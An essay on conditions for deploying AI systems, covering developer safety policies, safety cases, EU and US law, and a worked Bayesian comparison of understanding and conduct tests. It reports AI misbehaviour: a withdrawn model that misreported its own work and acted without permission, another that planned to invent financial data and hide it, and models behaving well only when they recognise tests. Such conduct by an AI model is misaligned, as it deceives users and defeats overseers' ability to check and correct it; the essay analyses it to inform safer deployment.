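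Much of the testing under these policies concerns safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that the company built to find ways past its filters for biological weapons. The company then compared the results with what outside participants had found for rewards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also deals with conduct. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers don't want, rests on eight claims. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. None of the eight claims is that the models understand human values.

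OpenAI comes closest to asking for value understanding in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, and not just follow instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, if it tells her so and lets her correct it. But the Model Spec is a training target, and OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully meet it, so meeting it can't have been a condition of their release.

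### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, at times using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

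Nothing in her account suggests that the model didn't know what honesty or permission was. OpenAI hopes to build later models by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning, which suggests that it thinks the problem lies in how the model was trained to behave rather than in a lack of knowledge. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably pass a test of value understanding, as would the agent that could explain the rule about the father's bills and then broke it.

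The decision is weaker evidence that developers will hold back a dangerous model when doing so is costly. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI's previous model was less than a month old. The reasons Jain gave don't correspond to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so it isn't clear that the framework would have required OpenAI to stop.

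Conduct tests also miss failures. In July 2026, OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use. In September, OpenAI published six further cases from training and testing. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

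### Safety cases

After a model is tested, someone still has to argue that its score shows a particular use is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls this a safety case, meaning an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

In a safety case for a chatbot that advises families, the developer might claim that the chatbot rarely recommends overruling a parent who can still decide for himself, and cite several thousand test conversations as evidence. The developer would also have to defend the assumption that the chatbot behaves the same way with real families, and explain how anyone would find out if it didn't. One of the supporting claims could be about value understanding, for example that the chatbot notices the parent's refusal even when his daughter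 mentions it only in passing.

The guidelines for safety cases that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026 cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they deal with training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring them. Under the guidelines, developers should, for instance, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. thezvi considers the guidelines a great improvement if OpenAI carries them out, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

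By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it reached the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that reviewers judge all the protections together, given what the model can do and what it has access to. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model because it can't yet rely on the model's behaviour. As the model gains wider access, safety has to depend more on how it behaves. If understanding improves behaviour in unfamiliar cases, it should matter most after release, when the model meets situations that nobody has tested.

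### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. Its list of high-risk uses covers most of the fields in the previous section. It includes software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness, decides eligibility for public benefits or triages emergency patients, along with certain uses in education, policing, migration and the courts. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk.

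The developer of such a system must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, automatically record its operation, and allow human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act does not require the system to understand anyone's values.

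Most of these duties don't apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a developer can sell a hiring tool in the EU without meeting them, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

The daughter's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, because giving families general advice isn't on the list. If a judge used the same model to help apply the law to her petition, that use would count as high-risk. This distinction makes sense insofar as the court's decision binds her father and the chatbot's advice doesn't, but the advice may determine whether she files the petition.

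Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The EU's code of practice for these models covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Bad advice that slightly harmed a million families would not qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under both sets of rules.

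American credit law comes closer to requiring the right reasons. A lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give her the specific, principal reasons that actually led to the refusal. A fluent explanation that a model made up afterwards would not comply. But a lender could comply fully by giving the true reason, even if that reason was morally poor.

### Arguments about a condition

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct case for testing understanding before release. In *ValueDCG*, they call correct understanding of human values the key guarantee that language models will be harmless. "Guarantee" is too strong, given the agents that broke rules they could state. Their score would also be a poor condition for deployment, since a weak model can do well on it. Testing before release is still useful, because if a system doesn't notice the father's refusal, it is better to find out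 before families use it.

Haas and colleagues' case for treating moral competence as evidence for safe deployment is stronger, because competence should carry over to new situations. But it is too early to make competence a legal condition, since there is no accepted test and people disagree about which reasons are right. If a regulator picked one substitution test, developers would train their models to pass it, and passing would soon be weaker evidence of competence.

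Others would rely on testing how a model behaves and on containing it, which is roughly what OpenAI does. We care about understanding mostly because of what a system will do, so it seems sensible to observe its behaviour directly. But the tests must resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently because it recognises them. Containment also works much better for actions than for advice. Isolating a computer can stop an agent from reaching a bank, but it can't stop a chatbot from persuading the daughter to go to court.

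The AI Act judges the whole arrangement, including the people who oversee the system. An average model may well be safer than a better model working alone if a good social worker checks its advice and has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree. If she approves 200 recommendations a day, her approval mainly changes who is blamed for mistakes.

Finally, some people think that certain decisions should stay with humans however well a model performs. If the father is going to lose control of his affairs, he can reasonably expect a judge to hear him and answer for the decision, and he can expect to be able to appeal. A more accurate model doesn't give him any of this. Some reply that courts are slow and inconsistent, and that a long wait could leave him in danger. That is a good reason to let a model prepare the files, but the judge must still read them. European law already sets some limits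 on what can be left to software. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or profile, and data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects.

Testing for values can also do harm if people read too much into the results. Rakshit and colleagues warn in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* that automated value audits could create a false sense of safety if they replace human oversight. They add that a fixed list of values may favour some moral and cultural views over others. They advise against treating their own auditing tools as sufficient safeguards, and recommend combining them with human evaluation, review by experts in the field and independent evaluation.

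### How much a pass would tell us

A test is more useful as a condition of deployment the more differently safe and unsafe systems score on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 candidate systems adhere to the values in question and 200 don't. An understanding test passes 98% of the systems that adhere and 95% of those that don't. A conduct test passes 95% and 20%, respectively.

| Result | Adhere | Don't adhere | Share that adheres |
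|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the understanding test | 784 | 190 | 80.5% |
| Fail the understanding test | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Pass the conduct test | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Fail the conduct test | 40 | 160 | 20% |

Before any test, we would be 80% confident that a system adheres. Passing the understanding test would raise this only to 80.5%, because nearly every system passes, including most of those that don't adhere. Passing the conduct test would raise it to 95%.

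In general, if a share p of the systems adhere, and the test passes a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the others, then

P(adheres | pass) = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

The ratio a/b determines how much a pass should raise our confidence. It is 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.03 for the understanding test and 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for the conduct test. If the tests' errors are unrelated, adding the understanding test to the conduct test would raise our confidence from 95% to only about 95.1%.

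Passing the understanding test is not sufficient for adherence, since 190 systems pass it and don't adhere. It isn't necessary either, because 16 systems, most of those that fail the test, still adhere. Some of these 16 might do a narrow job by following fixed rules, and others might understand human values but misread the format of the test.

Understanding is still useful, because an adviser fully committed to the father's welfare may give bad advice if it overlooks what he cares about. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 systems would give acceptable advice to families, and that a harder test, built from realistic conversations, passes 90% of the acceptable advisers and 40% of the others. Then 720 acceptable advisers and 80 unacceptable ones pass, so a pass raises our confidence that a system would give acceptable advice from 80% to 90%. A hard test of understanding for a specific job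 could therefore be worth requiring even if a general one isn't.

The conduct test may also be less informative than it looks, because a model that understands people very well may be especially good at working out what its testers want to see. If half of the 200 systems that don't adhere recognise the test and behave well during it, 120 of them pass instead of 40, and a pass raises our confidence only to 86%.

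### Tools, advisers and agents

Testing a narrow tool for value understanding is mostly a waste of effort. A program that reads the father's bills and lists the amounts due needs to be accurate and keep the data private. Requiring it to understand benevolence would exclude a cheap, predictable program and might push the developer towards a large general model that can do much more than the job requires. The AI Act similarly exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, even in high-risk fields, unless they profile people.

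An adviser needs understanding much more, because noticing what matters to people is a large part of its job. No list of rules could cover everything the daughter might mention. It is therefore reasonable to require that an adviser recognise the relevant considerations in realistic cases before it is deployed, as long as testers also check whether its advice takes them into account.

An autonomous agent needs enough understanding to see that people would object to an action nobody thought to forbid, such as selling the father's piano to pay for his carer. The decision to deploy it, though, should depend on its conduct, its permissions and people's ability to stop it. A high score on understanding is not enough reason to give it access to his bank account. Since one model can serve in all three roles, any condition has to apply to a particular use, not to the model as a whole, and approval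 for one use shouldn't carry over to another.

### What a workable requirement would contain

Suppose a city wants to offer a chatbot to people who care for elderly parents. The city's requirement should first state that the chatbot will answer questions from carers in that city, and that it will not assess anyone's mental capacity or file anything in court. If the supplier later connects the chatbot to users' email, the city should have to approve it again.

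Next, before testing, the city has to state whose values apply. It might decide that a parent's wishes come first, within the law, while he is able to make the decision, and that the carer's own life also counts. Elderly people should help write this statement, since they bear most of the consequences and will rarely use the chatbot themselves. Where reasonable people disagree, the standard could require the chatbot to explain the disagreement.

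The test cases should come from real requests that the developer hasn't seen. Some should state the father's refusal openly and others should only imply it, and in some the daughter should push back. If the chatbot gives bad advice, testers can check whether it noticed the refusal. This test of understanding helps diagnose the failure, because a chatbot that missed the refusal needs a different remedy from one that noticed it and ignored it.

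Thresholds should depend on how serious the mistake is. The city might accept a chatbot that fails to mention respite care in 3% of its answers, but want it to recommend overruling a capable parent in fewer than one in 1,000. If a chatbot makes no such mistake in n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. The city would therefore need about 3,000 relevant cases without a failure, assuming that the chatbot behaves the same way in use as in testing. The city should also compare the chatbot with what families have now, because a standard that no social worker could meet might leave families with no advice.

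After the launch, the city should have people review a random sample of conversations, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Parents also need a way to complain, because a daughter who likes the advice won't report it. How fast monitoring has to work depends on the use. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem in its internal systems. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An hour is fast enough for most bad advice, but an agent could empty a bank account in that time, so it should need permission before each large payment.

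Someone other than the supplier has to make the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their own safety group, although a board committee oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that it gives the evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

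Independent evaluators don't help much if the people in charge want to ignore them. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that specific rules and new laws won't be enough without a change of culture. The city can at least name an official who is responsible for the chatbot and has the power to switch it off without the supplier's consent.
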